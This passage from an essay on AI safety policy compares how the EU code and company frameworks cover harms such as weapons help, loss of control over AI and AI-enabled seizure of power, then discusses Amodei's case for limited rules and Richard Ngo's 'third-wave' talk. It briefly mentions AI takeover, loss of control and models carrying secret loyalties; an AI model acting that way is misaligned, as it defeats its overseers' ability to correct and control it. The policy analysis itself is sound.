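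| Harm | Where it is named | Test, threshold or duty |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons or cyberattacks | All four lists | Required tests in the EU code, thresholds in company frameworks |
| Loss of control over AI | All four lists | Required tests in the EU code, warning levels in some company frameworks |
| Seizure of power with AI | Hendrycks and colleagues, Amodei | Only the code's general duty to look for other large risks |
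| Lost jobs | Hendrycks and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report, Amodei | Only the code's general duty to look for other large risks |

The lists of harms have grown, but the specific duties still follow the two-part model fairly closely. One practical reason is that a laboratory can test before release whether a model can break into a computer, but not whether it will put translators out of work, which depends on what thousands of employers do. Labour law, taxes and election rules also still apply to jobs and elections where the AI codes leave them out. Leaving out the seizure of power is harder to excuse, because outsiders could check a model for secret loyalties before release and examine who inside the company can remove its safeguards.

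Amodei would start with limited binding rules, because rules can backfire and they coerce sceptics who may turn out to be right. He would go further only on stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". That standard suits cyberattacks, where a single incident can supply the evidence, but it works much less well for a slow loss of income or influence, which may never look imminent.

### Ngo on political and social thinking

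The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks people who work on AI safety are poorly prepared for questions like these. *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (Ngo 2025), the text of a 2024 talk, divides the movement's history into three waves. In the first, from about 2005 to 2013, the movement worked out ideas. In the second, it founded and funded organisations, including safety teams inside AI laboratories. In the third, which brought open letters, summits and government safety institutes, it began to affect whole countries.

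Ngo argues that the habits that served the second wave are dangerous in the third. A founder can gamble on enormous success because the worst outcome for a company is usually bankruptcy, but a campaigner who shapes a national law can also do enormous harm. He offers environmentalism as a warning, claiming that the movement caused climate change by blocking nuclear power. He admits the claim is controversial and tells his audience to discount his provocations somewhat. It is much too strong, since countries burned coal and oil for many other reasons. But well-meant campaigns do sometimes obstruct their own goals, and he lists ways AI safety might do so. Restrictions on open models could slow research into how models work, central control over AI could make an AI takeover easier, and badly written rules could stop companies from using better safety methods.

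Ngo wants people in the field to study the large forces that will determine how such measures turn out. The two he names are technology, which lets a few very talented people affect the whole world, and growing bureaucracy, which makes it harder for everyone else to get things done. He says this subject is far outside his expertise and asks others to improve on his attempt. His theory is too general to help a government decide whether to license AI models, and he gives no way to choose between it and a rival theory.

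Ngo's plan to learn from the movement's past mistakes is more useful. He intended to offer bounties of roughly $2,000 to $5,000 for good accounts of what the movement could have done better. Investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits to reconstruct one week of the Hugging Face affair. Safety laws and policies seldom get such close scrutiny, although a bad one could do more damage and last much longer.
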